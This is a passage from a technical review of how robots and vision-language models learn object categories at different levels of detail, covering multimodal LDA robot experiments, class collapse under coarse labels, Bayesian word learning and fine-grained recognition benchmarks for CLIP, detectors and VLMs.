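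The network's starting point matters most for robots. Saxe and colleagues state that their solution does not hold for a network that already has substantial knowledge, and most current VLAs begin as pretrained VLMs. The theory therefore describes how a vision model learns from scratch better than it describes how the model changes when engineers fine-tune it on robot demonstrations.

According to the theory, a network learns the superordinate level first when the data are strictly hierarchical. But if members of different basic-level categories are sufficiently unlike each other, the basic level can have larger singular values, and the network then learns that level first.

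### Robots that sort objects by sight, sound and touch

Before VLAs existed, researchers in Japan built robots that formed categories by handling objects. *Online Object Categorization Using Multimodal Information Autonomously Acquired by a Mobile Robot* (Araki, Nakamura and colleagues, 2012) describes one of them. The robot photographed each object from 36 viewpoints, squeezed it five times with a hand containing 162 touch sensors, and shook it next to a microphone. Volunteers described each object in words. Software then reduced the data to counts of 500 standard visual features, 50 sound features, 15 touch features and 145 words.

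The robot sorted these counts with multimodal latent Dirichlet allocation (MLDA), a version of a method for finding the topics in a collection of documents. It rests on a simple story about where the features come from:

1. Each object has its own mixture of *K* hidden categories.
2. Each category has its own probabilities for the features of each sense. One category might make a rattling sound likely, for example, and another a soft surface.
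3. To produce one feature of an object, the model draws a category from the object's mixture and then draws a feature from that category's probabilities for the sense in question.

Learning works backwards from the observed features to the categories. The software first assigns every feature to a category at random. It then goes through the features again and again, and reassigns each one to category *k* with a probability proportional to

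(*N*ₖⱼ + α) × (*N*ₘ𝓌ₖ + π) / (*N*ₘₖ + *W*ₘπ)

The first factor grows with *N*ₖⱼ, the number of object *j*'s features already in category *k*. The second factor is roughly feature *w*'s share of all the features of sense *m* in that category. *W*ₘ is the number of possible features for the sense, and α and π are constants that keep the probabilities above zero. As a result, an object's features tend to end up in one category, and objects with similar features tend to end up in the same category.

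MLDA also groups objects by the features they share, although it is not a neural network and has no modes that grow at different speeds. Araki and colleagues tested it on 50 household objects and compared its categories with those that people had formed. The robot sorted about 70% of the objects correctly when the researchers gave it descriptions of only five, and 90.8% when they gave it descriptions of 35.

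When words were scarce, the robot tended to group plastic drink bottles with shampoo bottles because they sounded alike, and yarn with plush toys because they felt alike. The bottle mistake comes close to merging two kinds of one category, whereas the yarn mistake joins objects from different categories. Both show that adding a sense can make merging worse, because the sense may contribute more shared features than distinguishing ones. The experiment tested how the robot sorted objects, not which one it fetched on request.

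This robot computed its visual features with a fixed procedure. *Robot Concept Acquisition Based on Interaction Between Probabilistic and Deep Generative Models* (2021) describes a later system in which a neural network learns image features without labels. This system sorted objects about as accurately as the previous model.

### The coin and the button

Words can separate objects that look the same to a robot. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Word Discovery based on Double Articulation Analysis with Co-occurrence Cues*, Taniguchi, Murakami and colleagues (2022) illustrate this with a coin and a button. Both are small and round, so MLDA may put them in one category. But people say "This is a coin found on the street corner" about one and "A round button fell" about the other. If the robot can pick the words "coin" and "button" out of the speech, each object gains a feature that the other lacks.

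The coin and the button are only an illustration. Taniguchi and colleagues tested their system on 24 objects from seven categories, including bottles, balls and spray cans, with 75 spoken Japanese sentences about them. The system had to find the words in the recordings itself. It sorted 56% of the objects correctly without words, 70% with the words it found, and 87.5% with correct transcripts. The results show that words help with sorting, but the test didn't measure how well they separate lookalikes, because the categories differed more than a coin and a button do.

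Words help only if they are given enough weight. A few spoken words could have little effect beside the thousands of visual features of an object, so the software rescales the counts for each sense to a chosen total, which serves as its weight. When Taniguchi and colleagues reduced the weight of the words from 200 to 20 during learning, accuracy fell to 56%, the same as with no words. When they raised it from 0 to 200 as the system became better at finding words, accuracy reached 74%.

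The worked example shows why the choice of word matters. If each item's specific name counts as an extra feature of its own, the singular values become √10 and √2, and their ratio drops from 3 to 2.2. If people call both vehicles "vehicle" and both fruits "fruit", the names become shared features and the ratio rises from 3 to 3.3, so the bus and the truck are relatively harder to tell apart than without names.

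### Who chooses the number of categories

Even with a good name, the software cannot separate the coin from the button if it has no spare category for one of them. In the basic form of MLDA, researchers set the number of categories, *K*, in advance. Taniguchi and colleagues set it to seven, the number of categories in their collection, and acknowledge this as a limitation.

Araki and colleagues chose the number of groups, *K*, by asking nine volunteers to sort the 50 objects into between 8 and 14 groups. The volunteers agreed with one another most when there were 11. With fewer than ten groups, they had to combine categories, and different people combined different ones. The researchers therefore set *K* to 11 and used the most common sorting as the correct answer. The robot's accuracy of 90.8% measures how closely its groups matched that sorting, at a level of detail that people had chosen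 for it.

A single number of categories, *K*, may not suit every word. Nakamura, Nagai and Iwahashi (2010), in *Forming Abstract Concept Using Multiple Multimodal LDA Models*, point out that a fixed *K* yields only categories as broad or narrow as the designer had in mind. They trained 136 models on 33 objects, varying the number of categories from 2 to 10 and the weights given to colour, shape, sound and touch. A person then taught the robot words for 20 of the objects, and for each word the software chose the model and category that fitted it best.

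"Yellow" fitted best with five categories. Fewer categories put objects of other colours in the yellow group, and more categories split the yellow objects up. The fit for "plushie" kept improving as the number of categories rose. The words determined how finely the robot divided the objects, so "fire engine" would presumably need a finer division than "vehicle". Nakamura and colleagues did not measure how accurate the chosen categories were.

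Software can also estimate the number of categories, *K*, from the data, as Nakamura, Araki and colleagues (2013) did in *Multimodal Object Categorization Based on Hierarchical Dirichlet Process by a Robot*. People then do not have to fix *K* in advance, but the estimate still depends on judgements about which features the robot records, how much weight each sense gets, and how readily the model creates a new category. A robot can also keep categories at several levels at once. Taniguchi, Nagai and colleagues (2015), in *Symbol Emergence in Robotics*, describe a hierarchical version of MLDA that formed "plastic bottle" as a subcategory of "water container". A robot with such a hierarchy could use the broad group for one request and the narrow group for another.

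The statistician Christian Hennig argues that whether a clustering is correct depends on its purpose. In *What are the true clusters?* (2015), he asks researchers to state what kind of clusters a problem needs before they choose a method. *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015) distinguishes "realist" aims, which are to find groups that exist in the world, from "constructive" aims, which are to divide the data for some practical use. Sorting toys into vehicles and fruit may be exactly right for a robot that puts them away, and grouping all the vehicles together becomes a problem only when someone asks for a specific kind, such as the fire engine.

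A robot may not be able to learn every division that people find useful. *An empirical comparison and characterisation of nine popular clustering methods* (2021) notes that the classes people regard as true may not match any pattern in the data. If the robot's sensors record nothing that distinguishes two kinds of object, changing *K* will not separate them.

### Finding objects without knowing their kind

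Recent research on "object discovery" is mostly about locating objects rather than grouping similar ones. *DADO* (2025) combines attention and depth information to locate objects without labels. *Should We Skip Diffusion?* (2026) tests image features by using them to locate the most prominent object in a picture. The method located that object in 42.5% of the images in one standard collection and 31.1% in another when it used features from one image-generating model. A correct answer requires only the object's location, so a system could score 100% without distinguishing a bus from a truck.

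Movement offers another way to find objects, because the parts of an object usually move together. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Object Concepts Emerge from Motion*, used this to outline objects automatically in 7,163 hours of video. They then used contrastive learning to train a network to represent pixels of the same object similarly and pixels of different objects differently. The training pushes the representations of two identical buses apart just as it does those of a bus and a truck, so it teaches the network to separate individual objects rather than kinds. They tested the network on tasks such as estimating depth and planning a car's route.

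They also report that two widely used vision models, DINO and CLIP, focus on categories and do not adequately capture individual objects. Their comparison doesn't establish that the models merge the members of a category, because it relies on pictures that compress each model's features into a few dimensions, keeping the strongest differences and discarding the weak ones. The full features could still distinguish a bus from a truck.

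Generalized category discovery, a separate line of work, does try to find new kinds. The learner gets labels for some classes and sorts unlabelled images that include both those classes and others. *Fourier Self-Supervision for Fine-Grained Generalized Category Discovery*, a 2026 paper, applies this approach to closely related kinds. The labelled classes show the learner how finely to divide the rest, which it cannot determine from the images alone.

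## How coarse labels erase finer distinctions

A network that learns without labels separates vehicles from fruit before it separates buses from fire engines, and training may stop before it learns the finer distinction. Specific labels usually help it learn that distinction. But if people label both buses and fire engines "vehicle", further training can remove a difference between them that the network had already learned. This evidence comes from image classifiers, not robots, but much of it concerns kinds of object, whereas most of the robot tests concern colour, size or position.

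### Why one label leads to one point

In supervised contrastive learning, images count as matching, and are pulled towards similar embeddings, if they have the same label. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Balanced*, write the loss for one image *x* as

*L*(*x*) = −(1/|*P*|) Σ₊ log [ e^(*s*₊/τ) / (e^(*s*₊/τ) + Σ₋ e^(*s*₋/τ)) ]

*P* is the set of other images in the batch with the same label as *x*. The sum Σ₊ runs over *P*, and Σ₋ runs over the images with a different label. Each *s* is the similarity between the embedding of *x* and that of another image. Because all embeddings have length 1, *s* lies between −1 and 1. The temperature τ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss.

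The loss falls as images with the same label become more similar and images with different labels become less similar. Similarity reaches its maximum of 1 only when two embeddings are identical, so the same-label part of the loss is lowest when all vehicles share one embedding. The different-label part is lowest when the labels are as far apart as possible. Both parts are lowest when all images with the same label share one point and the points for different labels are evenly spaced. Graf, Hofer, Niethammer and Kwitt proved in 2021 that this arrangement, called class collapse, minimises the loss for a network flexible enough to put any image anywhere.

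A small example shows why training tends towards collapse. Suppose a bus, a fire engine, an apple and a pear lie on a circle, labelled "vehicle" or "fruit", with τ set to 0.5. If the two vehicles share one point and the two fruits share the opposite point, the loss is 0.036 per image. If the members of each pair are instead 60 degrees apart, centred on the same two points, the loss is 0.170. Both arrangements separate vehicles from fruit perfectly, but training favours the one that puts the bus and the fire engine at the same point.

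Similarly, once an ordinary classifier labels every training image correctly, further training shrinks the remaining differences between its representations of images with the same label. Papyan and colleagues named this effect neural collapse in 2020.

Researchers use a test called coarse-to-fine transfer to measure how much coarse labels erase finer distinctions. They train a network on coarse labels, freeze it, and then train a linear probe on its embeddings to identify the finer classes. Chen and colleagues prove that for a fully collapsed network, the error on this test approaches its maximum as the amount of data grows.

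### Learned first and lost later

Collapse on the training images may not carry over to new ones. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, studied this in a simplified model with a related loss. Each image is a list of numbers in which one direction, *v*₁, carries the class, another, *v*₂, carries the subclass, and the rest carry background and noise. In their example, the class is dog or cat and the subclass is fluffy or not. The network multiplies the image by a matrix of weights *W*, so ‖*Wv*₂‖ measures how strongly the embedding responds to fluffiness.

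Every *W* that minimises the loss gives all training images of dogs the same embedding, but the minimisers differ on new images. With some of them, a linear probe can tell fluffy dogs from others almost perfectly. These networks respond to fluffiness, but on each training image an opposite response to that image's noise cancels it out. New images contain different noise, so the response to fluffiness reappears. This cancelling requires extra weight, and the minimiser with the smallest weights doesn't respond to fluffiness at all (‖*Wv*₂‖ = 0), so no linear probe can do better than guessing.

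Networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps and tends to find simple solutions. Xue and colleagues prove that a network trained this way learns the subclass early in training if the subclass feature's average is far enough from zero. In their simulations, the network later lost the subclass, as four groups of test images separated and then merged into two. They did not prove that this loss happens, but they conjecture that the tendency toward simple solutions causes it.

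They then tested a real network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs with 100 classes grouped into 20 superclasses of five. One superclass, "vehicles 1", contains the bicycle, bus, motorcycle, pickup truck and train. They trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, using only the 20 superclass labels. At different stages of training, they used a linear probe to measure how well its embeddings distinguished the 100 classes in test images.

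Accuracy on the 100 classes rose for about 200 epochs (passes through the training data), then fell to a low level as further training merged classes that had become distinguishable. Some classes had reached about 80% before the decline. Accuracy on the 20 superclasses, which were the labels used in training, never fell, so an engineer who checked only those labels would have seen steady improvement.

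In a comparison of losses on the same data, a linear probe on the network trained this way scored 26% on the 100 classes. A probe that always recognised the superclass and guessed among its five members would score 20%, so the linear probe could recover some of the finer information, but not much.

### When finer kinds survive

Ordinary classifiers can keep much more. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a similar collection, into five pairs: airplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, and deer with truck. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels until it made no errors on the training images and, by the standard measures, its representations of images with the same label had collapsed into a tight cluster. Yet inside each cluster they found two smaller ones, one for each original class.

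To see how much of the distinction remained, the researchers had software split each cluster in two without access to the original labels. A linear probe trained on the reconstructed classes identified the ten original classes in test images with more than 93% accuracy, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels. The smaller clusters remained after 1,000 epochs.

The outcome changes when the merged classes look alike, unlike deer and trucks. Yang and colleagues also trained a network on the 20 natural superclasses of CIFAR-100. Within "vehicles 1", bicycles and motorcycles mixed together but stayed apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs also mixed with lobsters. When the researchers grouped the 100 classes at random, the classes within each group stayed much more distinct. They judged this from two-dimensional maps of the embeddings, so the study doesn't report how often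 the network confuses a bicycle with a motorcycle.

The theory in the same paper has a similar limit. Yang and colleagues prove that a small network can keep two clusters apart even when they share a label, but the proof assumes that clusters with the same label differ as much as clusters with different labels. This assumption may fit deer and trucks, but it does not fit buses and fire engines.

Whether the finer clusters survive also depends on the network and its training settings. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the ResNet and DenseNet designs kept them, but the older VGG design did not. The clusters were clearer with some learning rates and some strengths of weight decay, which is a penalty on large weights. If weight decay affects the clusters, that would fit Xue and colleagues' finding that the solution with the smallest weights collapses, although Yang and colleagues leave the cause to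 future work.

Results can differ even with the same labels and the same type of loss. Chen and colleagues trained with a supervised contrastive loss on the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100 and measured 56% accuracy on the 100 classes, more than twice Xue and colleagues' 26%. Chen and colleagues also used an ordinary classification loss and two techniques that discourage overfitting. The length of training could matter too, since accuracy in Xue and colleagues' experiment rose and then fell. The damage done by coarse labels therefore varies, and the only way to know what a particular network has kept is to test it on the finer classes.

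The differences that remain after training on coarse labels may also be too small for a robot to use directly. A linear probe trained on fine labels can magnify a slight difference between the representations of a bus and a fire engine, but a detector that only compares similarity scores does not.

### Losses that keep members of a class apart

One remedy is to change the loss so that images with the same label no longer gain from sharing a point. Chen and colleagues combine two terms:

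*L* = (1 − α)*L*₁ + α*L*₂

*L*₁ is the supervised contrastive loss given above, and α sets the balance. The added term is

*L*₂ = −log [ e^(*s*′/τ) / Σ₊ e^(*s*₊/τ) ]

where *s*′ is the similarity between an image and an altered copy of it, such as a crop. *L*₂ is low when the image is close to its own copy and far from other images with the same label. It therefore pushes vehicles away from one another.

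Training has to keep similar images together as well as spread the vehicles out, because if the network is flexible enough to produce any arrangement, shuffling the buses and fire engines among the available positions leaves the loss unchanged. The altered copies help do this, and removing them lowered accuracy by 35 points. Chen and colleagues also add an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, so its internal signals have to retain details that the label omits.

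Their analysis links the error on finer classes to the ratio σ/*s*. For fire engines, σ is the average distance of fire engine embeddings from their centre, and *s* is the average distance of all vehicle embeddings from theirs. A low ratio means fire engines are close together compared with vehicles as a whole. On real data, the ratio reached a maximum of 1.94 with the supervised loss alone and was at most 1.05 with the added term.

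The researchers tested the method on five image collections, training on coarse labels and then probing for the finer classes. For CIFAR-10, the only training labels were "animal" and "vehicle", and the probe tested whether the network could still distinguish basic-level kinds such as automobile and truck. The table gives the percentage of test images that the probe classified correctly. Every network trained with an ordinary classification loss on the coarse labels, and the columns differ in what was combined with this loss. The first column adds a contrastive loss that doesn't use labels and matches each image only with altered copies of itself.

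| Collection (coarse labels → finer classes) | Label-free contrastive loss | Supervised contrastive loss | Supervised, with added term | Supervised, with added term and autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (2 → 10) | 77.6 | 51.8 | 77.1 | 79.1 |
| CIFAR-100 (20 → 100) | 60.5 | 56.1 | 58.7 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-100, unequal class sizes (20 → 100) | 56.4 | 49.8 | 53.5 | 59.7 |
| MNIST handwritten digits (2 → 10) | 98.4 | 95.4 | 98.5 | 99.0 |
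| TinyImageNet (67 → 200) | 44.9 | 43.9 | 45.8 | 49.6 |

The full method beat the supervised loss by 11.1 points on average, and the added term alone beat it by 7.3. But the label-free contrastive loss also beat the supervised loss on all five collections, by 8.2 points on average. Ignoring the labels in the contrastive part of training therefore achieves most of the gain, and the full method is only 2.9 points better than the label-free loss.

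The gap between the two losses was greatest on CIFAR-10, where accuracy on the ten classes was about a third lower with the supervised contrastive loss than with the label-free one. Chen and colleagues suggest that collapse is easier with fewer labels. The case with few labels is also the most like a tray of toys labelled only "vehicle" and "fruit".

In *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025) object to the term that Chen and colleagues add. By itself, that term can be lowest when images with the same label are further apart than images with different labels. This would place a bus closer to an apple than to a fire engine that shares its label. Lee, Oh and colleagues recommend the standard label-free contrastive loss as the second term, because it pushes each image away from all the others.

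Chen and colleagues' own measurements give little support to this worry. They also tried the standard term, which beat theirs by at most half a point on three of the five datasets. It did worse by 3.0 and 5.5 points on the other two, both versions of CIFAR-100.

Lee and colleagues also work out how large α must be to prevent an exact collapse when the second term is the standard one. With *m* labels and many images per label, the condition is approximately

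α > *m* / (*m* − 1 + e^(*m*/((*m* − 1)τ)))

For ten labels, the minimum is 0.80 at a temperature of 0.9 and 0.55 at a temperature of 0.5. At the common setting of 0.1, it is below 0.001, so almost any use of the second term is enough.

Even without an exact collapse, the embeddings within a class may not differ in useful ways. Lee and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet-100, which has 100 labels, and measured the variance of the embeddings within each class. On this scale, the variances within and between classes add up to at most 1, so more spread inside a class leaves less separation between classes. Raising α from 0 to 0.2 increased the variance within classes only from 0.014 to 0.021.

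The best results came at α = 0.5, with a variance of 0.133. At that setting, accuracy averaged 69.1% on 11 other image collections, compared with 68.0% for the supervised loss alone. On a collection of bird species, accuracy rose from 36.1% to 38.5%. These gains are small, and the test differs from Chen and colleagues' because the networks had to learn new classes rather than the hidden subclasses of their training labels.

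In this experiment, dropping the labels altogether lowered average accuracy to 63.1%, so the 100 labels of ImageNet-100 helped the networks learn new classes.

Xue and colleagues show another weakness of training without labels. If the embedding is too small to hold every feature, easy but irrelevant ones, such as the background, can crowd out those that distinguish the classes. They added an irrelevant signal to the CIFAR-100 images and again probed for the 100 classes. Label-free training scored 34%, the supervised loss 28% and a combination of the two 36%. On the original images, the combination raised accuracy from 26% to 41%. The combination gave the supervised loss 80% of the weight, so a fairly small label-free part recovered much of the finer information.

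### A new word from three examples

These experiments use thousands of labelled images, but someone teaching a robot at home would name only a few objects. The robot would still have to work out how general each name is. Suppose a person shows it three different toy fire engines and calls each one a "fep". The word could mean fire engine, truck or vehicle. All three meanings fit all three examples, so the robot cannot choose between them by ruling out meanings that do not fit.

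People manage to narrow such words down, and Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, explain how they might do it. A learner weighs each possible meaning *h* by its probability given the examples *X*:

*p*(*h* | *X*) ∝ *p*(*X* | *h*) *p*(*h*)

The prior *p*(*h*) is how plausible the meaning was beforehand. The likelihood *p*(*X* | *h*) is how probable the examples would be if the word had that meaning. If someone draws *n* examples at random from the |*h*| objects that the word covers, then

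*p*(*X* | *h*) = (1/|*h*|)ⁿ

when all the examples fit, and 0 otherwise. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle. Smaller categories that fit the examples get more credit, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

Suppose the robot knows of 100 vehicles, of which 30 are trucks, and 10 of those trucks are fire engines. One example favours "fire engine" over "vehicle" by 10 to 1, and three examples favour it by 10³, or 1,000 to 1. If all three meanings were equally plausible at first, their probabilities change as follows.

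| Meaning of "fep" | Objects covered | After one fire engine | After three fire engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire engine | 10 | 69.8% | 96.3% |
| Truck | 30 | 23.3% | 3.6% |
| Vehicle | 100 | 7.0% | 0.1% |

A bus is a fep only if "fep" means "vehicle", so the probability that the robot should accept a bus drops from 7% to 0.1%. Three examples can also overcome a strong initial expectation. If the robot initially considered "vehicle" 20 times as plausible as "fire engine", one example would leave "vehicle" ahead by 2 to 1, but three would put "fire engine" ahead by 50 to 1.

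This depends on how the examples were chosen. Three fire engines in a row would be a strange coincidence if a teacher were choosing at random from all vehicles. But if the robot picks up three fire engines and the teacher only confirms that each one is a fep, the robot would have picked the same objects whatever the word meant. The likelihood is then 1 for every meaning that fits, so the three examples do not favour "fire engine" over "vehicle". The same applies when people name whatever object a robot picked up in an old recording.

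People seem to take this into account. In a related study that Xu and Tenenbaum describe, an experimenter named one unfamiliar object, then either named two similar ones or asked the learner to find two more. Learners who were asked chose similar objects, and the experimenter confirmed their choices, so both groups ended up with nearly the same three examples. Adults and preschool children restricted the word to the narrow category when the experimenter had chosen all three examples, but extended it to the basic-level category when they had chosen two themselves.

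A counterexample narrows a word's meaning however the objects were selected. If the teacher says that a bus is not a fep, "fep" cannot mean "vehicle", and if a pickup is not a fep, it cannot mean "truck". A statement such as "feps are a kind of truck" also rules out "vehicle".

Xu and Tenenbaum tested the size principle with photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles. They showed 22 adults one or three examples of a new word and asked which other objects it applied to. After one example, such as a Dalmatian, the adults extended the word to 76% of the other members of the basic-level category, such as other dogs. After three Dalmatians, they did so for only 16%, while still accepting 95% of the other Dalmatians. The narrow vehicle category was "yellow truck", so that part of the test mixed colour with kind.

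Children aged three and four showed the same pattern with toys. They extended the word to 40% of the basic-level matches after seeing one object named, but to only 6% after seeing three similar objects named. The experimenter named the single object three times, so both groups heard the word equally often. Seeing more objects, rather than hearing the word more often, therefore narrowed the meaning. By the same reasoning, a thousand demonstrations with one toy fire engine would count as a single example of what "fire engine" covers.

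### Few labels for children and networks

A learner that only tracks which features accompany a word has no reason to narrow the word's meaning. As Xu and Tenenbaum point out, if three Dalmatians are called "fep", the word accompanies the features of dogs just as consistently as the features of Dalmatians. Some models of word learning avoid this problem by treating an example of one word as a counterexample to every other word. That would separate "bus" from "fire engine", but it would also wrongly imply that something called a fire engine is not a vehicle.

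Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, compared how 24 children aged five to seven and a ResNet-18 network learned categories of unfamiliar objects from a few labels. Size, shape or surface pattern defined each category, so the study did not test levels of category or the size principle. Learners saw six pairs of objects, with labels for one, three or all six pairs, and then had to identify new members of the category.

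In "clear" pairs, the relevant feature was easy to isolate, for example because two objects differed in nothing else. In "confusing" pairs, other features such as colour made it harder to isolate. The table gives the average percentage correct.

| Defining feature and type of pair | Children, 1 labelled pair | Children, 6 labelled pairs | Network, 1 labelled pair | Network, 6 labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
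| Size, clear | 69 | 100 | 91 | 90 |
| Size, confusing | 56 | 48 | 100 | 100 |
| Shape, clear | 100 | 96 | 53 | 80 |
| Shape, confusing | 79 | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| Pattern, clear | 100 | 100 | 68 | 90 |
| Pattern, confusing | 81 | 82 | 72 | 93 |

Children learned shapes well from a single labelled pair but had trouble with size, while the network did the opposite. Extra labels made no reliable difference to the children overall. They helped the network with patterns, and with shape in clear pairs but not in confusing ones. The network's trouble with shape could make it harder to learn the names of vehicles, because a toy bus and a toy fire engine may differ more reliably in shape than in size.

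The comparison is rough because only about eight children contributed to each figure, and their score counted how many of the six category members they found, while the network's score counted every test image. The network also had an advantage over the children, who heard only "Look at these!" for unlabelled pairs, because it received a signal showing whether the two objects belonged together. Even with that help, the network stayed close to the 50% chance level on shape when it had one labelled pair.

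Qiu and Leong leave the effect of pretraining to future work. Most VLAs start from models already trained on many captioned images, so they may need far fewer examples than this network did to use shape.

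## What models trained on web images and captions know about specific kinds

Most VLAs start from a VLM, and VLMs learn much of what they know about objects from captioned pictures on the web. What they learn therefore depends on what people write under their pictures, rather than on a fixed list of labels such as "vehicle" and "fruit". A robot that brings the bus instead of the fire engine may be repeating a mistake its VLM learned from those captions, or it may have started from a VLM that could tell the two apart.

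### How captions teach a distinction

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, set the pattern for this kind of training. One network turns an image into an embedding and another does the same for a text. Training takes a batch of *N* images with their captions and reduces, for each image *i*, the loss

*L*ᵢ = −log [ e^(*s*ᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(*s*ᵢⱼ/τ) ]

where *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between image *i* and caption *j*, τ is the temperature, and the sum runs over all *N* captions. A second term does the same for each caption over all the images. This is contrastive learning, but each image matches only its own caption and not every image with the same label, so the loss does not by itself push all vehicles towards class collapse.

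The loss rewards a model for telling two kinds of object apart only if captions distinguish them. If people caption both toys "a toy truck", separating them doesn't lower the loss. The two kinds also have to appear in the same batch. Suppose a model can't tell fire engines from buses, in pictures or in words. If a batch contains one fire engine, no bus and otherwise unrelated pictures, the model can still match every caption, and the loss can be close to zero. If the batch also contains a bus, the model can only give the two captions equal probability, which adds a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, for each of the two images.

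If one picture in 10,000 shows a bus, a batch of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including one, and a batch of 30,000 has a 95% chance. Larger batches therefore train the model to make finer distinctions, but even then it gets little training on kinds that hardly ever appear on the web. The model can also match pictures to captions without telling the vehicles apart if, for example, one caption mentions a fire station and the other mentions rain.

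### Web captions favour fairly specific names

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Recognition with Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained on web images and captions do not simply recognize broad categories well and specific kinds badly. The study started with the 1,000 specific classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection, and added 820 broader classes from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. A picture of a leopard then also counts as a big cat, a feline and an animal.

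A model can search for pictures of felines by comparing each picture with the word "feline", or by comparing it with the names of specific kinds, such as "leopard", "lion" and "tiger", and keeping the highest score. The table gives mean average precision, which is 100 when every correct picture ranks above every wrong one.

| Model and training data | Specific classes | Broader classes, by their own names | Broader classes, by the specific names under them |
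|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (large), 400 million captioned images | 65.1 | 33.6 | 72.3 |
| OpenCLIP (largest), 2 billion captioned images | 68.3 | 32.7 | 74.9 |
| UniCL, 14 million captioned images | 35.8 | 20.1 | 47.6 |
| UniCL, ImageNet-21K category names | 26.3 | 38.2 | 41.2 |

The specific and broader classes differ in difficulty, so only the last two columns can be compared fairly. In those columns, the caption-trained models found felines much better using specific names like "leopard" and "lion" than using the word "feline". Specific names helped for 775 of the 820 broader classes. More data and larger networks did not close the gap, which was slightly wider for larger OpenCLIP models.

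The captions probably explain much of this. Xu and colleagues counted how often class names occur in the captions that OpenCLIP learned from. More specific names were more common up to a point, but very specific ones, such as rare breeds, were scarce. Accuracy followed the same pattern. Their tests of UniCL with several sets of training data also support this explanation. After training on ImageNet-21K, whose category names include many broad ones, UniCL recognised broad names better than the much larger CLIP.

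So these models make errors with both broader and narrower terms. A robot that relies on such a model could do worse when asked for "a vehicle" than when asked for "a bus", and could also fail when asked for a particular make of bus.

The same study found that the similarity score partly measures how much a text resembles a typical caption. The researchers mixed correct texts with 100 wrong ones and had the smaller CLIP model rank them for each picture. The model scored 95 when the wrong texts were captions of random pictures, but 28 when they were captions with one noun changed to an object that was not in the picture. With those altered captions, it scored 4, no better than a random order, if the correct text was just a label such as "a photo of a dog". This problem affects software that labels an object by choosing between long and short descriptions, but not a detector that compares one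 phrase with several objects, because the wording is the same for all of them.

### Detectors that knew the object but not its colour

Open-vocabulary detectors find objects that match whatever phrase the user types. *Vision-Language Model for Object Detection and Segmentation* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that these detectors extend CLIP's approach from whole images to regions. Some compare the embeddings of a region and the phrase, while others, such as Grounding DINO, combine text and image features at several stages.

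*The devil is in the fine-grained details* (Bianchi, Carrara and colleagues, 2023) tests how closely these detectors follow a description. Each object in its benchmark, FG-OVD, has one correct caption, such as "a light grey stone bench", and several wrong ones. In the easiest test, the wrong captions describe other objects. In the hardest, they differ from the correct caption in a single attribute: colour, material, pattern or transparency. The benchmark tests whether detectors can distinguish attributes (a brown dog from a black dog) rather than kinds (a golden retriever from a Labrador).

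With five wrong captions per object, Detic had the best mean average precision of the eight detectors in the easiest test (69.7) and the worst in the hardest (11.5). The large version of OWL fell from 65.1 to 26.5, and Grounding DINO from 62.7 to 16.6. Bianchi and colleagues link Detic's result to its training on images labelled only by class, which made it better at recognising categories but worse at recognising attributes. Colour was the easiest attribute for most of the detectors, perhaps because captions mention it more often than transparency or pattern.

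A detector can fail because it draws its box in the wrong place or because it matches the box to the wrong words. To separate these causes, Bianchi, Carrara and colleagues (2024), in *Is CLIP the main roadblock for fine-grained open-world perception?*, cut each object out of its picture and gave the cut-out to CLIP. CLIP did well on the same tests as the detectors built on it, and struggled on the same ones. In the hardest test, it ranked the correct caption about fourth of eleven on average, where guessing would rank it sixth. Misplaced boxes therefore caused only a small part of the detectors' errors.

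CLIP's embeddings already contained the information. The researchers kept CLIP fixed and trained one extra linear layer on the image side and another on the text side, which re-weight the numbers in the embeddings before the comparison. Over the eight tests, the correct caption's average rank improved from 2.98 to 1.46, where guessing would give about 5.3. However, training on attributes made the model worse at matching photographs with captions in general. It picked the right caption first for 37% of photographs, compared with 48% when the extra layers were trained only on ordinary captions. Changing only the text side reduced this loss, with 41% correct, and gave an average rank of 1.57.

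These detectors date from 2021 to 2023, so their scores are out of date. Later detectors learn from richer text. For example, DetCLIPv3 (2024) trains on automatically written labels at several levels of detail. The mechanism still matters for any robot that picks the object with the highest similarity score, because that score can fail to reflect a difference that the embeddings contain.

### Current VLMs, level by level

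Newer VLMs pass the image to a language model, which writes an answer. In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested these models with about a million questions about the kinds of things shown in 13 image collections. InternVL3, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, told birds from insects in 99.8% of multiple-choice questions, and birds of different genera, such as an albatross and a gull, in 90.8%. It told apart species of the same genus, such as the black-footed and the Laysan albatross, in 61.2% of multiple-choice questions and 62.5% of true-or-false questions, where guessing gives 50%.

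GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also became less accurate at each finer level and had trouble with closely related species. Newer models have replaced both.

The hardest of these questions require finer distinctions than any on the toy tray. For most people "bird" is a basic-level category, so telling an albatross from a gull is already a subordinate distinction, and telling two albatross species apart is finer still. A bus and a fire engine differ more than two albatross species do. Results are also better for man-made objects than for bird species. On photographs of 100 aircraft variants, Qwen2.5-VL answered 94.8% of multiple-choice questions correctly, InternVL3 85.5%, and the older LLaVA-1.5 58.8%. None of these pictures show toys, which may differ from the real objects in shape and proportions.

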